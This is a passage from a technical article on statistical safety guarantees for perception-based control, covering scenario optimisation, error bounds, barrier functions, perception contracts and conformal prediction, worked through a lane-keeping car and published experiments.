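It is also useful when the real requirement is too hard to optimise directly. In a second example, Carè and colleagues stabilise an upright pendulum with uncertain mass, length and friction. The closed loop's poles, the roots of its characteristic polynomial, determine how quickly it settles and how much it oscillates. The poles should have real part at most −0.7 and a damping coefficient of at least 0.5, but they depend on the controller's coefficients in a complicated way. The researchers therefore solve a simpler linear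 program that brings the polynomial's coefficients close to those of a well-behaved reference.

Eight of 2,000 sampled pendulums determined that solution. With δ = 10⁻⁵, the coefficients of a new pendulum's polynomial fall outside the computed ranges with probability at most 1.64 percent. But coefficients within those ranges do not guarantee good poles. When the poles were tested directly, just under a tenth of the sampled pendulums failed, and the certified upper bound on the failure probability was 13.91 percent. A second theorem puts the true failure probability between 5.07 and 13.56 percent. The lower limit shows that the controller itself falls short, so a more precise analysis could not reduce the figure to one or two percent.

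The engineer can also relax the requirement and read off the effect:

| Largest permitted real part | Certified failure probability |
|---|---|
| −0.7 | 5.07% to 13.56% |
| −0.6 | 2.32% to 9.85% |
| −0.5 | 0 to 4.66% |
| −0.4 | 0 to 2.17% |

Moving from −0.7 to −0.4 lengthens the settling time by about 75 percent. If the engineer picks a row after seeing the results, the δ values for all the rows add up, as they do for repeated tests.

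The lower limits need the extra assumption that the support list is unique with probability one, which can fail if, for example, there are duplicate samples. Wooding and colleagues built checks for this into their software, but the checks can only cover samples that have been drawn, so they leave the final judgement to the user.

### Hundreds of design variables

For large d, the number of samples in the classical bound grows in proportion to d. Lauer (2023), in *Margin theory for the scenario-based approach to robust optimization in high dimension*, removes the explicit dependence on d by requiring every sampled constraint to hold with room to spare, f(θ, wᵢ) ≤ −γ. A design that satisfies the samples by a wide margin is less likely to fail on a slightly different plant. For a single constraint that is the inner product of a vector built from the plant and a vector built from the design,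 plus a term that depends only on the plant, the sample size is

N ≥ (2τΛ/γ + √(ln(1/δ)/2))² / ε²

where τ is the greatest length of the plant vector and Λ that of the design vector. The result needs no convexity and holds for every design in the search region, so the solver does not have to find the optimum.

In Lauer's example, with τΛ/γ = 2, ε = 0.03 and δ = 0.001, about 38,000 samples are enough for any number of design variables d. This is fewer than the explicit scenario formula requires when d is at least 573, and fewer than the exact binomial condition requires when d is above about a thousand. The number of samples grows as 1/ε², so the method is least attractive where ε must be small.

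The number of variables can also affect the bound through Λ. If a design has a million variables, each between −1 and 1, the design vector can have a length of 1,000. With τ/γ = 1, the formula then requires about 4.5 billion samples. The bound is useful when the engineer can confine the search to a small region, for example around a good preliminary design.

### What happens with a neural network

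Suppose the design variables are the weights of a perception map that locates the lane in camera images. If the map is a network with a million weights, then d = 10⁶, and the explicit scenario formula requires slightly more than 200 million samples at ε = 0.01 and δ = 10⁻⁶. If each sample were a one-minute drive, collecting them would take 380 years of driving. The exact condition halves the number of samples, but still requires at least 100 per weight.

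Even that many samples would not produce a certificate, because the theorem requires a convex problem and the training problem is not convex. For example, averaging the weights of two good networks can produce a useless one. Without convexity, the number of support constraints is no longer limited to d. *A scenario approach for non-convex control design* (2014) gives a counterexample in which their number has no upper bound.

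The complexity theory does not require convexity, but ordinary training violates its conditions. Training usually processes the images in small random batches, so their order affects the final weights. Adding an image that the network already reads correctly still shifts the weights slightly, although the second condition requires no change. In that sense, almost every training image helps determine the network, and k is close to N.

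*Robustness certificates in data-driven non-convex optimization with additively-uncertain constraints* (Gallo, Zoggia and colleagues, 2026) describes further obstacles in nonconvex problems, even when the conditions hold. The theory certifies the optimal solution, which a solver may not find. Finding a support list may mean removing samples one at a time and re-solving the whole problem each time. *Online Complexity Estimation for Repetitive Scenario Design* (2025) reports that the computation needed to find the complexity is typically exponential in N. And since k can be as large as N, nobody can say in advance how many samples will be enough.

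Some nonconvex problems have enough structure to give a sample bound similar to the convex one. Gallo and colleagues study constraints of the form g(x) ≤ b(w), where the uncertainty w changes only the limit b. For each such constraint, the sample with the tightest limit makes all the others redundant. With q constraints, at most q samples therefore determine the whole permitted region, whatever the shape of g and however many design variables there are. A problem with ten constraints needs the same 3,260 samples as a convex problem with ten variables, and the certificate covers any feasible design, optimal or not. Predictive control of a linear plant with additive disturbances fits this form, even if the actuator has only a few discrete settings. A neural network that takes camera images as input does not fit it, because the image affects the output through every layer and so changes more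 than the limit.

Pick-to-Learn, the method of Paccagnan and colleagues, works with any training algorithm, including neural-network training. It starts with an initial controller and an empty training set. In each round, it finds the sample on which the current controller does worst, adds it to the training set, and trains again. It stops when the controller satisfies the requirement on every sample outside the training set. The samples it never picked then serve as the fresh test, and the size of the training set replaces k in ε(k).

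Paccagnan and colleagues tested the method on a Duffing oscillator, a nonlinear system with two state variables, by using it to draw a region that would contain the system's final state. They used 2,000 samples, 200 of them for the initial guess. The method gave an upper bound, with 99 percent confidence, on the probability that a new state would fall outside the region. This bound averaged 3.4 percent over the repeated experiments. The region was more than ten percent smaller than those from methods that set data aside for testing or calibration, at a comparable bound.

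For a neural network controller that uses camera images, the difficulty is the number of samples it must train on. The certified bound is never below k/N, where k is the number of samples used for training and N is the total, so certifying ε = 0.01 requires the algorithm to train on fewer than 1% of the samples and handle all the others correctly. An extended version can stop before the controller handles every remaining sample correctly, but the failures are added to k. Starting from a network trained on other data helps because only the samples used to correct it count toward k. PAC-Bayes bounds replace this count with a measure of how far training moves a distribution over controllers from one chosen beforehand.

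An engineer who can collect fresh samples does not need any of these bounds, and can train the network by any method, freeze it and apply the zero-failure test. The drawback is that the test data cannot be used for training. Each test run must also be a complete drive, because a labelled photograph shows the error on one image but not how the closed loop responds to it.

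## From a bound on perception error to a safe closed loop

With the zero-failure test, any change to the network or the controller requires new drives. An engineer can instead bound the error of the perception map and then use ordinary robust control to prove that the closed loop stays safe for every error within the bound.

### How much error the lane controller tolerates

With a camera, the lane controller receives x + e instead of x, where e is the perception error in metres. It steers by u = −0.5·(x + e), so the closed loop becomes

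x(k+1) = (a − 0.5)·x(k) − 0.5·e(k)

In the worst case, a = 1.4, the car is one metre from the centre, and the perception map underestimates that offset. The car's next offset is then 0.9 + 0.5·|e|, which is within one metre only if |e| is at most 0.2 metres. If the error stays within this limit at every step, a car that starts within one metre of the centre stays there for every a between 0.8 and 1.4.

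Persistent errors do more harm than isolated ones. If a car with a = 1.4 is at the lane centre, a single error of 0.4 metres moves it 0.2 metres, and the loop then brings it back. The same error repeated at every step pushes the car past one metre on the seventh step. In the long run, a constant error shifts this car by five times the size of the error, a factor called the loop's sensitivity to measurement error.

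The sensitivity depends on the controller. With a gain of 1.1 instead of 0.5, the loop would tolerate errors of up to 0.64 metres over the same range of a. The sensitivity at a = 1.4 would fall from 5 to about 1.6, but at a = 0.8 it would rise from 0.7 to about 1.6.

### An error at a single position

A small average error does not guarantee that the error stays within the limit at every step. *Certainty Equivalent Perception-Based Control* (Dean and Recht, 2020) gives an example of an unstable system whose perception map is exact everywhere in its working range except at one point, and whose state still grows without bound.

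The lane car with a = 1.4 can reproduce the example. The controller steers towards a target t, with u = −0.5·(estimate − t). The map returns the exact offset inside the lane, except at 0.4 metres, where it returns 0. It also returns 0 at one metre and beyond, where it has no training data.

| Step | Target (m) | Offset with exact perception (m) | Offset with the faulty map (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
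| 0 | 0.80 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.88 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.72 | 1.40 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.65 | 1.96 |

At step 1 the car reaches the bad point, and the controller steers as if the car were still at the centre. This puts the car at an offset of one metre, where the map returns 0 again. The target is now also 0, so the controller stops steering and the offset grows by 40 percent per step. By step 10 it is almost 15 metres, even though all the targets were inside the lane.

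A car would almost never land on exactly 0.4 metres by chance, so suppose the map fails everywhere from 0.40 to 0.41 metres. It would still be right on 99.5 percent of test images spread evenly across the lane, but a car that starts this manoeuvre from the centre would be lost every time. The closed loop determines which positions the car visits, so a controller can repeatedly steer the car into the few places where perception fails.

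The single bad point would have mattered little if the map had worked beyond one metre. The engineer therefore needs an error bound that holds at every position in some region, and a controller that keeps the car there.

### Staying close to the training data

Dean and colleagues had combined these two requirements in 2019, in what they believed was the first such guarantee for a vision-based control system. They assume that the plant is linear and known, and that only the camera is not. For each training image the engineer knows the true state, and therefore the error. The key assumption is that the error changes gradually nearby. Within a radius r of each training state, moving a distance D away changes the error by at most S·D, where S is the slope bound. If R₀ is the largest error on the training images, the error at distance D is at most

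R₀ + S·D

The safe set here consists of the states where this bound stays below a chosen limit. Outside it, nothing limits the error.

How far the system strays from the training states depends in turn on the error. Let D₀ be the distance it would stray with perfect perception, and let Φ be the loop's sensitivity to measurement error. With errors of at most E, it strays at most D₀ + Φ·E. Substituting E = R₀ + S·D and solving for D gives

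D ≤ (D₀ + Φ·R₀) / (1 − Φ·S)

The guarantee holds if Φ·S is below 1 and the right side is no larger than r. In the lane example, Φ is 5 in the worst case. Suppose S is 0.1 and the car starts at the centre, where the engineer has a training image with an error of 0.05 metres. The car then stays within 0.5 metres of the centre, and the error never exceeds 0.1 metres.

At S = 0.2 the denominator is zero and the analysis gives no bound. Above this slope, the loop can actually become unstable. A map that always reports three quarters of the true offset has an error slope of 0.25 and gives the car with a = 1.4 a closed-loop factor of 1.4 − 0.375 = 1.025, so the loop is unstable. Dean and colleagues prove that for a certain class of systems the condition cannot be relaxed, because some error function with slope S destabilises the loop once Φ reaches 1/S.

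Adding the condition to the controller design as a constraint gives a problem that is convex for each chosen error limit. A linear controller cannot both make the loop arbitrarily insensitive to perception errors and follow a changing route arbitrarily closely, so the design must balance the two.

The slope bound has to come from data. Dean and colleagues sample densely around each training state, take the steepest slope they observe and add a margin. The margin depends on how abruptly the error can change between samples, which cannot be determined from the samples alone. Covering a ball of radius r with points at spacing s takes about (r/s)^d samples, where d is the number of state variables.

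The experiments used synthetic 64-by-64-pixel images of a blurry white circle and 800-by-600 dashboard images from CARLA, a driving simulator. The circle and the car each had to follow a repeating path. For CARLA, the perception maps were a convolutional neural network trained on about 30,000 images and a visual odometry system that matched each new image against about 200 reference images. Across 200 runs for each map, the robust controllers kept the system within a bounded distance of the training data. Standard controllers, designed without the slope constraint, drove the system away from the data until perception failed.

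The images were realistic, but the simulated car moved according to a simple linear model. Visual odometry may also violate the slope assumption, because its error can jump when it matches the wrong features. The robust controller still kept the car safe in those runs.

### Barrier functions with room for error

Many vehicles and robots have nonlinear dynamics. For these, engineers often use a control barrier function, h(x), which is positive inside the safe set, zero on its boundary and negative outside. In the lane example, h could be 1 − x². At every state in the safe set, some control input must keep the rate of change of h above −α(h), where α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. This lets h fall while the system is well inside the set, but the maximum rate of fall shrinks to zero as the system nears the boundary. A safety filter changes the ordinary controller's proposed input as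 little as possible to satisfy the inequality.

The filter needs the true state. Dean, Taylor and colleagues (2020), in *Guaranteeing Safety of Learned Perception Modules via Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions*, adapt it to an estimate x̂ whose error is at most ε̄. They evaluate the condition at x̂ and demand a surplus:

ḣ(x̂, u) − ε̄·(L₁ + L₂·‖u‖) ≥ −α(h(x̂))

Here ḣ is the rate of change of h, and the constants L₁ and L₂ limit how fast the terms of the inequality can vary with the state. The size of the input, ‖u‖, appears because an input's effect depends on the state, so an error in the estimated state can matter more when the input is large. A function h is a measurement-robust control barrier function if, for every possible measurement from the safe set, some input satisfies the inequality strictly. Any sufficiently smooth controller that satisfies the inequality then keeps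 the true state in the safe set. When ε̄ = 0, the inequality reduces to the ordinary condition.

The same analysis gives the largest tolerable error at each state. This limit is larger where the input strongly affects h or where the machine's own motion is already safe. It is smaller elsewhere, so the engineer should collect more training images there.

Dean and colleagues tried this on a simulated Segway that had to keep its pitch angle and pitch rate within a safe set. A virtual camera filmed it from a fixed position, and a regression model trained on 800 labelled images estimated the Segway's position and pitch. From the same starting state, the Segway left the safe set under the standard filter but stayed inside under the robust filter, with ε̄ set to 0.2. The largest estimation error in the robust run was 0.201, just over the assumed limit, so the theorem did not strictly cover that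 run. They also estimated the constants in the inequality from a grid of states instead of deriving them.

### Perception contracts

A single limit such as 0.2 metres is stricter than necessary in most of the lane. At the centre, the lane car can tolerate an error of two metres in either direction for one step. One metre from the centre, it can tolerate the map underestimating the offset by only 0.2 metres, but overestimating it by up to 2.6 metres.

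Sayan Mitra's group at the University of Illinois describes such limits with perception contracts. A contract M assigns to each state x a set M(x) of permitted perception outputs, and it must satisfy conformance and correctness. Conformance means that the real perception map produces an output in M(x) for every state x in the safe set and every environment in a stated range. Correctness means that if the controller receives any output in M(x), the next state is still in the safe set. Together, these conditions imply that the closed loop is safe. For the lane car, the limits in the previous paragraph give the largest contract that satisfies correctness.

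Hsieh, Li and colleagues introduced the idea in *Verifying Controllers with Vision-based Perception Using Safe Approximate Abstractions* and applied it to a simulated electric car that finds its lane with LaneNet, a published neural network. They divide the car's possible offsets and headings into cells and fit a linear function to the network's outputs in each cell to capture its typical bias. They then draw the largest circle around the fitted value in which every output leads to a safe next state. This construction ensures correctness, and they also check it by running a program verifier on the control code.

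Hsieh and colleagues measure conformance on at least 300 simulated images per cell rather than prove it, which would be at least as hard as verifying the neural network itself. By Hoeffding's inequality, the true share of conforming outputs in a cell is at most 6.2 percentage points below the measured share, with 90 percent confidence. More than 90 percent of the network's outputs conformed in some cells, but very few did near the lane centre, because the tracking error was required never to grow. This requirement is stricter than staying in the lane, and a car that is exactly centred can meet it only with nearly perfect perception.

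They warn against reading these shares as probabilities that the car is safe. The shares describe single images drawn evenly from the simulator, while a real drive has its own distribution of conditions. A drive also contains thousands of images, so even 99.9 percent conformance would allow several violations.

### Contracts at run time

A contract takes the true state as input, but that state is not available to a moving car. In *Learning-based Inverse Perception Contracts and Applications*, Sun, Yang and Mitra (2023) reverse the contract, so that it takes the perceived value and returns a set that should contain the true one. They trained a small neural network to output this set as an ellipsoid and used it to land a real quadcopter on a pad. The quadcopter landed if the ellipsoid fit within the landing tolerance, and otherwise flew closer and measured again. It landed safely in all ten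 runs, while the same procedure failed in nine of ten when it treated every measurement as correct.

Sun and colleagues also prove a PAC bound on the probability that the true position lies outside the ellipsoid. The bound contains a term proportional to the square root of the ratio of network weights to samples. With roughly 10,000 weights and 5,000 samples, that term alone is likely to exceed 1, which would make the bound uninformative. The measured error rate was 0.19 percent, but it held only under the training conditions. Most of the perception error came from the camera image lagging behind the quadcopter's position data. When they increased the lag beyond the training setting, the error rate rose to 11.05 percent.

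The 0.19 percent is also an average over all measurements, but the quadcopter lands only after measurements with small ellipsoids. If the network is overconfident, its errors will be more common among those measurements.

*Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (Miao, Darir and Mitra, 2026) applies a similar idea to adaptive cruise control, in which a car keeps its lane and its distance from the vehicle ahead. For each perception output, a neural network estimates the set of states that could have produced it, and the controller acts on the most dangerous state in the set. For example, if fog makes a 30-metre gap indistinguishable from a 20-metre one, the car brakes as if the gap were 20 metres.

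Miao and colleagues assume that the controller would be safe with perfect perception, and that experts have listed the weather and lighting factors that matter most. They prove that if the perception map conforms to its contract, the true state belongs to the contract's set of possible states, but they do not prove that the learned version of this set always contains the true state. In simulation, the correction prevented violations in 33 of the 45 scenarios in which the original system had violated safety, and trips took 2.8 percent longer on average. The researchers say the correction failed in the other 12 because the learned set did not conform.

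### Planning a route that the camera can handle

Where perception error varies from place to place, a planner can also choose a route with smaller errors. *VISION-SLS* (Leeman, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) plans the route and the feedback controller together. It trains a network to compress the output of DINOv2, a pretrained vision network, to a few numbers that depend almost linearly on the state. It then fits a polynomial that estimates the largest remaining error at each state. The planner uses this estimate to compute a tube around the route that should contain every trajectory the disturbances and perception errors can produce, and it keeps the whole tube clear of obstacles.

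The proof shows that the vehicle satisfies every constraint over the planned period if all disturbances are bounded, the planner correctly bounds the error from linearising the vehicle's motion, and the polynomial never underestimates the perception error. The last condition depends on the calibration data. On 500 random test states, the polynomial bounded the error 91.4 percent of the time after calibration with 50 images, and 99 percent with 500. Using 1,500 images did not improve this further.

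Even with 99 percent coverage per state, violations of the bound can be common over a whole drive. A plan in the driving test had 30 steps, so if violations were independent, about 26 percent of drives would include at least one. Most of these violations would do no harm, because a tube has to allow for the worst combination of errors and most drives stay far from that worst case.

In that test, a simulated car crossed an occupied parking lot while an overhead camera filmed it, and a dark patch hid the middle of the scene. The planner routed the car around the patch. Leeman and colleagues ran 750 drives, and the car violated a constraint in 1.6 percent of them, compared with 6.5 percent when they planned the route as if perception were perfect. The proof rules out violations under its assumptions, so at least one assumption failed in the drives that had them.

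A real TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot, also drove through an office three times using its onboard camera and stayed inside the tube each time. With only three successful runs, the zero-failure bound on the failure probability is still 63 percent at 95 percent confidence.

### What pointwise accuracy costs

All these methods need a pointwise error bound. Dean and Recht calculate how many images it takes to learn a map from images to positions with such a bound. During training, a simple but noisy position sensor labels each image, and a controller drives the plant to positions spread evenly over the region. Their method estimates the position for a new image by averaging the recorded positions of the training images most similar to it. With high probability over the training data, the error bound holds at every position in the region at once, so the guarantee has a confidence parameter δ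 but no failure probability ε.

They then compare a controller that trusts this map with the same controller under perfect perception. The cost is the worst tracking error or control effort, and the extra cost is at most proportional to

(σ/T)^(1/(p+4))

where T is the number of training samples, σ is proportional to the noise of the training sensor, and p is the dimension of the part of the state that determines the image. The constant in front grows with the size of the region and with the loop's sensitivity to measurement error. Halving the bound multiplies the required data by 2^(p+4), apart from a logarithmic factor:

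| Dimension p | Data needed to halve the bound |
|---|---|
| 2 | 64 times as much |
| 3 | 128 times as much |
| 6 | 1,024 times as much |
| 20 | about 17 million times as much |

For comparison, halving ε in the zero-failure test only doubles the number of samples.

The rate is an upper limit for one simple method, and another method might need less data. But the cone-shaped peak example from Dietrich and colleagues shows that no method relying on smoothness alone can avoid exponential growth.

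Adding pixels does not change the exponent. If a sharper camera's image still depends only on the car's position, p is still 2. Dean and Recht used 2,000 training samples, with colour images of 300 by 400 pixels, or 360,000 values each. This was enough for a simulated drone with a downward-facing camera to follow a path inside the sampled area. On a path that left the area, its perception errors grew until the drone became unstable, and it did not get back on course even though its perception briefly recovered.

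A simulated car with a dashboard camera failed even though its path lay within the sampled positions. The camera's image also depends on the car's heading, so p was 3, and the training drives had covered only a few headings at each position. The car completed the same path when it used ORB-SLAM, a mapping system that keeps adding new images to its map during the drive.

On a real road, the image also depends on conditions that are not part of the car's state. If the training data had to cover these conditions as densely as they cover position, the height and direction of the sun and the density of fog would raise p from 3 to 6. Four other vehicles, each with a position and a heading, would raise it to 18, and halving the bound would then take about four million times as much data.

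Such conditions also undermine the assumptions behind the rate. The method needs the position to be a smooth function of the image, but a lorry that moves a few centimetres can hide a lane marking and change the estimate abruptly. In dense fog, two different positions can produce the same image, and no perception map can distinguish them. The sampling scheme also fails, because it relies on a controller to drive the plant to each required state, and the controller cannot control fog. Hsieh and colleagues point out that engineers may not know all the environmental factors that affect an image. They see no point in proving anything about the camera itself, although others replace it with a learned image generator that they can analyse.

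The effective dimension may be lower than this count suggests. Dean and colleagues note that many vision algorithms tolerate random pixel noise, changes in brightness and small obstructions, and their 2019 analysis extends to any disturbance to which the perception map has a bounded response. Pretrained networks such as DINOv2 may filter out more of the image variation that is irrelevant to position. Even so, Leeman and colleagues consider their error bound most reliable in conditions similar to those in the calibration images, and they would refit it for each new environment.

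## Estimating perception error from held-out data

A pointwise error bound requires either a slope assumption or an amount of data that grows exponentially with dimension. An engineer who accepts an average guarantee can avoid both with conformal prediction. This method uses a perception map's errors on held-out labelled images to calculate a limit that a new error will probably not exceed. It requires no assumptions about the network or the shape of the error distribution.

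### How split conformal prediction works

In split conformal prediction, the engineer divides the labelled images into two sets, trains the perception map on one and freezes it. The other is the calibration set. Each of its n images gets a score, which for the lane car is the distance in metres between the estimated and the true offset. The engineer sorts the scores from smallest to largest and takes as the error bound q the score with rank

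k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − ε)⌉

where the brackets mean rounding up and ε is the permitted probability that a new error exceeds q. Papers on conformal prediction usually write α for this probability and call 1 − ε the coverage.

With 999 calibration errors and ε = 0.01, k is 1,000 × 0.99 = 990. If the 990th smallest error is 0.18 metres, the error on a new image is at most 0.18 metres with probability at least 99 percent. That is just under the 0.2 metres that the lane controller tolerates.

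The proof uses only the ranks of the errors. The calibration errors and the new error make 1,000 in total. If they are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely, the new error is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 1,000. It exceeds q only if it is among the ten largest, which has a one percent probability. Ties can only lower this probability. Independent and identically distributed errors are always exchangeable. With fewer than 99 calibration errors, the formula gives a rank above n, and the bound is infinite.

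The 99 percent is an average over all images, so the misses can be concentrated in one kind of scene, such as night driving.

### Coverage for one particular calibration set

The 99 percent is also an average over calibration sets, but an engineer has only one. If the errors in that set happen to be small, the bound will cover less than 99 percent of later images. When the bound is the 990th smallest of 999 errors, its true coverage varies between calibration sets with a standard deviation of about 0.3 percentage points and is below 99 percent in about 46 percent of sets.

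Binny and Dixit (2025), in *Who Moved My Distribution?*, account for this with the beta distribution, which describes how the coverage varies. For the 990th smallest of 999 errors, the coverage is at least 98.1 percent in 99 percent of calibration sets. This is a PAC guarantee, with one probability for the new image and another for the calibration set:

Pr{ Pr(new error > q) ≤ ε } ≥ 1 − δ

To reach a chosen ε and δ, the engineer has to pick a higher rank. The rule that Cherenson and Panagou (2026), in *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems*, use is to take the smallest k for which

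Pr(B ≤ k − 1) ≥ 1 − δ

where B is the number of successes in n independent trials that each succeed with probability 1 − ε. To see why this works, consider the error level that exactly 99 percent of all images stay below. B counts the calibration errors below that level. The kth smallest error is too low only if at least k of them lie below it, and the rule limits the probability of this to δ.

For 999 calibration errors and ε = δ = 0.01, the rule gives k = 997, so only two of the errors may exceed the bound, compared with nine if the bound is the 990th smallest. This is the same binomial condition as in the test of a fixed controller that tolerates m failures, with m = n − k. That test certifies a failure probability for a fixed requirement, while conformal prediction fixes the failure probability and finds the error limit from the data. When k = n, the condition reduces to the zero-failure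 bound. If δ is lowered to 10⁻⁶ with ε still at 0.01, 999 errors are therefore too few for any finite bound. The engineer needs at least 1,375 errors, and with exactly that many must use the largest as the bound.

### Putting the error bound into a controller

A safety filter can use a conformal bound on perception error instead of an assumed one. Yang, Pappas and colleagues, in *Safe Perception-Based Control under Stochastic Sensor Uncertainty using Conformal Prediction*, do this with the measurement-robust barrier functions of Dean and colleagues. They lay a grid over the states and compute a conformal bound at each grid point from many noisy measurements taken there. The largest of these bounds, plus a term proportional to the grid spacing, applies at every state in the workspace. The added term also depends on how quickly the measurement and the network's output can change with the state,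 which they estimate by sampling.

The controller holds each command until the next measurement while the vehicle keeps moving, so the allowance Δ must cover the perception error plus the distance travelled between measurements. A larger Δ permits less frequent measurements, but it leaves fewer admissible commands because the filter requires a surplus proportional to Δ.

Yang and colleagues tested the filter on a simulated one-tenth-scale racing car in a corridor 1.5 metres wide. A lidar (laser rangefinder) on the car measured the distance to the walls along 64 beams, and a network estimated the car's position and heading from these distances. They trained the network on 400,000 data points and calibrated it on 12,500. With ε = 0.25, the error bound was 0.34, and they set Δ to 0.35. The car stayed safe in 93 of 100 runs of 30 seconds, compared with 16 of 100 for a standard filter that treated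 the estimate as exact.

The proof guarantees a much lower probability of safety than 93 percent. Each measurement is within the error bound with probability 75 percent, so the guaranteed probability of safety over m measurements is only 0.75^m. The allowance exceeds the error bound by 0.01 metres, and the car can travel at about 1.4 metres per second, so the controller has to measure at least once every 7 milliseconds. A run therefore needs more than 4,000 measurements, which makes the guaranteed probability practically zero. Most errors beyond the bound evidently did no harm, but the proof only covers runs without such errors.

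### From frames to journeys

A road vehicle has the same problem at any realistic coverage. A camera recording 10 frames per second produces 36,000 frames an hour, and with 99 percent coverage the error exceeds the bound in 360 of them on average. A safety proof that assumes the error stays within the bound does not apply to a journey that contains even one such frame, although the frame may not cause an accident.

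The union bound gives a simple way to limit the probability of any miss in an hour. It states that the probability of at least one of several events is at most the sum of their probabilities. To keep the hourly probability below 10⁻³, the engineer divides it by the number of frames:

10⁻³ / 36,000 ≈ 2.8 × 10⁻⁸ per frame

At this rate, the rank formula needs about 36 million calibration images to give a finite bound. The PAC version with δ = 10⁻⁶ needs about 500 million. The images must also be independent, and consecutive video frames are not.

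If misses occurred independently, the union bound would be almost exact. On a road they tend to cluster, because low sun or a dirty lens affects many frames in a row. Suppose misses always come in bursts of 36 seconds, or 360 frames. A miss rate of 10⁻⁵ per frame then means an average of 0.36 misses an hour, or one burst per thousand hours, so the hourly probability of a miss is about 10⁻³. To guarantee that same hourly probability, the union bound would require a per-frame miss rate 360 times lower, because it counts every frame of a burst as a separate failure.

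Scores from separate images cannot show this clustering, so an engineer who calibrates frame by frame cannot use it. Clustered misses are also more dangerous than isolated ones, because the lane car can recover from a single error but may not from a persistent one.

### One score per journey

The engineer can avoid the union bound by scoring each drive by its largest perception error. With 999 calibration drives of one hour each, the 990th smallest score bounds all 36,000 errors of a new drive at once, with probability 99 percent. This holds however the errors within a drive depend on each other, because the proof relies only on comparisons between whole drives.

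The drawback is that a whole drive counts as one sample. Cherenson and Panagou make the same point about teams of robots, where the sample size is the number of missions, not the number of robots. Their mission score can also tolerate some failures. For example, if five robots track a target and one is allowed to lose it, the score is the fourth smallest of the five robots' largest errors.

For an hourly miss probability of 10⁻³, the engineer needs at least 999 one-hour drives, or 13,809 for a PAC guarantee with δ = 10⁻⁶. The 999 drives contain about 36 million frames, as many as the frame-by-frame method needed, but these frames do not have to be independent. However, the engineer must record the car's true position throughout every drive, which requires a second, more accurate sensor.

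### Error bounds that depend on the state

A single error bound for a whole drive has to cover the moment with the largest error, so it is too cautious for the rest of the drive. Earlier methods let the bound vary with time. *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (Geng, Waite and colleagues, 2025) argues that perception error often depends more on the state than on the time. For example, images may blur at high speed, and lidar beams may reflect badly at certain angles.

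One method divides the states into M regions and scores a trajectory in each region by its largest perception error there. Each region gets its own conformal bound and a share of the total failure probability, and a union bound combines the regions. The failure probability is therefore split among regions rather than time steps. For a 90-step run with 95 percent overall coverage, a separate bound at each step would need 99.94 percent coverage and at least 1,799 calibration trajectories. With seven regions and equal shares, each bound needs about 99.3 percent coverage, for which 139 trajectories per region suffice.

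A reachability analysis then uses the regional bounds to enclose every state the plant can reach if all perception errors stay within those bounds. Errors at early steps affect all later states, so the search for good regions gives them more weight. If the error bounds hold for a whole run with probability 95 percent, the enclosure contains the whole run with at least that probability.

Geng and colleagues applied the method to Mountain Car, a standard simulated task in which a weak car must swing back and forth to climb a hill. One network estimated the car's position from blurred 400-by-600-pixel images, and another computed the thrust. They simulated 4,000 runs, using 500 to choose the regions, 1,500 to calibrate the bounds and 2,000 to test them. The comparison method lets the bound vary with time and uses an optimiser to choose weights for the time steps. Smaller widths in the table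 mean a less conservative analysis.

| Method | Sum of widths over all steps | Largest width at one step | Test coverage | Computing time (hours) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seven regions | 4.36 | 0.115 | 95.2% | 256 |
| Four regions | 5.27 | 0.168 | 95.4% | 107 |
| Two regions | 9.85 | 0.456 | 95.1% | 116 |
| Time-dependent, best result | 5.51 | 0.177 | 94.2% | 48 |

With seven regions, the total width was 21 percent smaller than with the best time-dependent bound, but the analysis took more than five times as long. When an enclosure overlaps two regions, the software must follow each possibility separately, which happens more often with more regions. Two regions were too coarse and gave worse results than the time-dependent method.

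The time-dependent method's coverage of 94.2 percent is consistent with its 95 percent guarantee. With about 1,800 calibration runs and 2,000 test runs, chance alone typically shifts coverage by about 0.7 percentage points. Both methods guarantee 95 percent only on average over calibration sets. An engineer could obtain a PAC guarantee by applying the binomial rule in each region and dividing δ among the regions.

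### When conditions change

The conformal prediction guarantee no longer holds if the errors in use come from a different distribution than the calibration errors, which is called distribution shift. The shift can be measured by the total variation distance ρ, the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions assign to any event. A miss is one such event, so its probability can rise from ε to at most ε + ρ. If ρ is 0.005, an engineer who wants 99 percent coverage in use can calibrate for 99.5 percent. But if five percent of journeys in use include fog and no calibration journey did, ρ is at least 0.05, and no finite bound can guarantee 99 percent coverage.

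Robust conformal prediction generalises this idea. The engineer chooses a measure of distance between distributions and assumes that the distribution in use lies within a distance r of the calibration distribution. The method then raises the error bound enough to cover the worst distribution within that distance. Some distance measures describe how far the errors move instead of how many of them change. For example, if the shift can increase each error by at most r metres, the engineer adds r to q.

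*When Environments Shift* (Rahaman, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) uses such an allowance to steer a simulated car around two moving obstacles. The method assumes that an observable quantity, such as traffic density, describes how the environment has changed. A generative model learns how prediction errors depend on this quantity and produces synthetic calibration errors for the current conditions. The robust allowance then only has to cover the remaining difference between the synthetic and real errors, so r stays small.

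Tests of the method used ten environments in which the obstacles moved slightly faster than in the calibration data and headed for different positions. With the allowance, coverage met the 90 percent target in every environment, and the car was almost always safe. Calibration on the original data alone led to frequent safety violations when the car planned its whole route at the start. Synthetic data without the allowance also led to violations. Replanning at every step prevented many collisions even where coverage was poor.

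The weak point of the method is r, which Rahaman and colleagues say nobody can know without prior information. They estimate r from data collected in the new conditions or, if they have none, from data collected in the most similar conditions available. Fog unlike any in the data would make both estimates unreliable. Monitors that detect unfamiliar inputs might flag the fog but would not supply a value for r.

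### When the controller causes the shift

The distribution can shift even if the weather and the road stay the same, because perception errors affect the car's actions, and its actions determine what the camera sees next. Suppose an engineer calibrates the camera on drives that stay within 0.3 metres of the lane centre and finds a small error bound. This bound would allow a controller to drive closer to the lane edge, for example to give a cyclist more room. There the camera sees the road from an angle that is rare in the calibration data, and its errors may be larger. New calibration drives would give a new bound, which would change the controller again.

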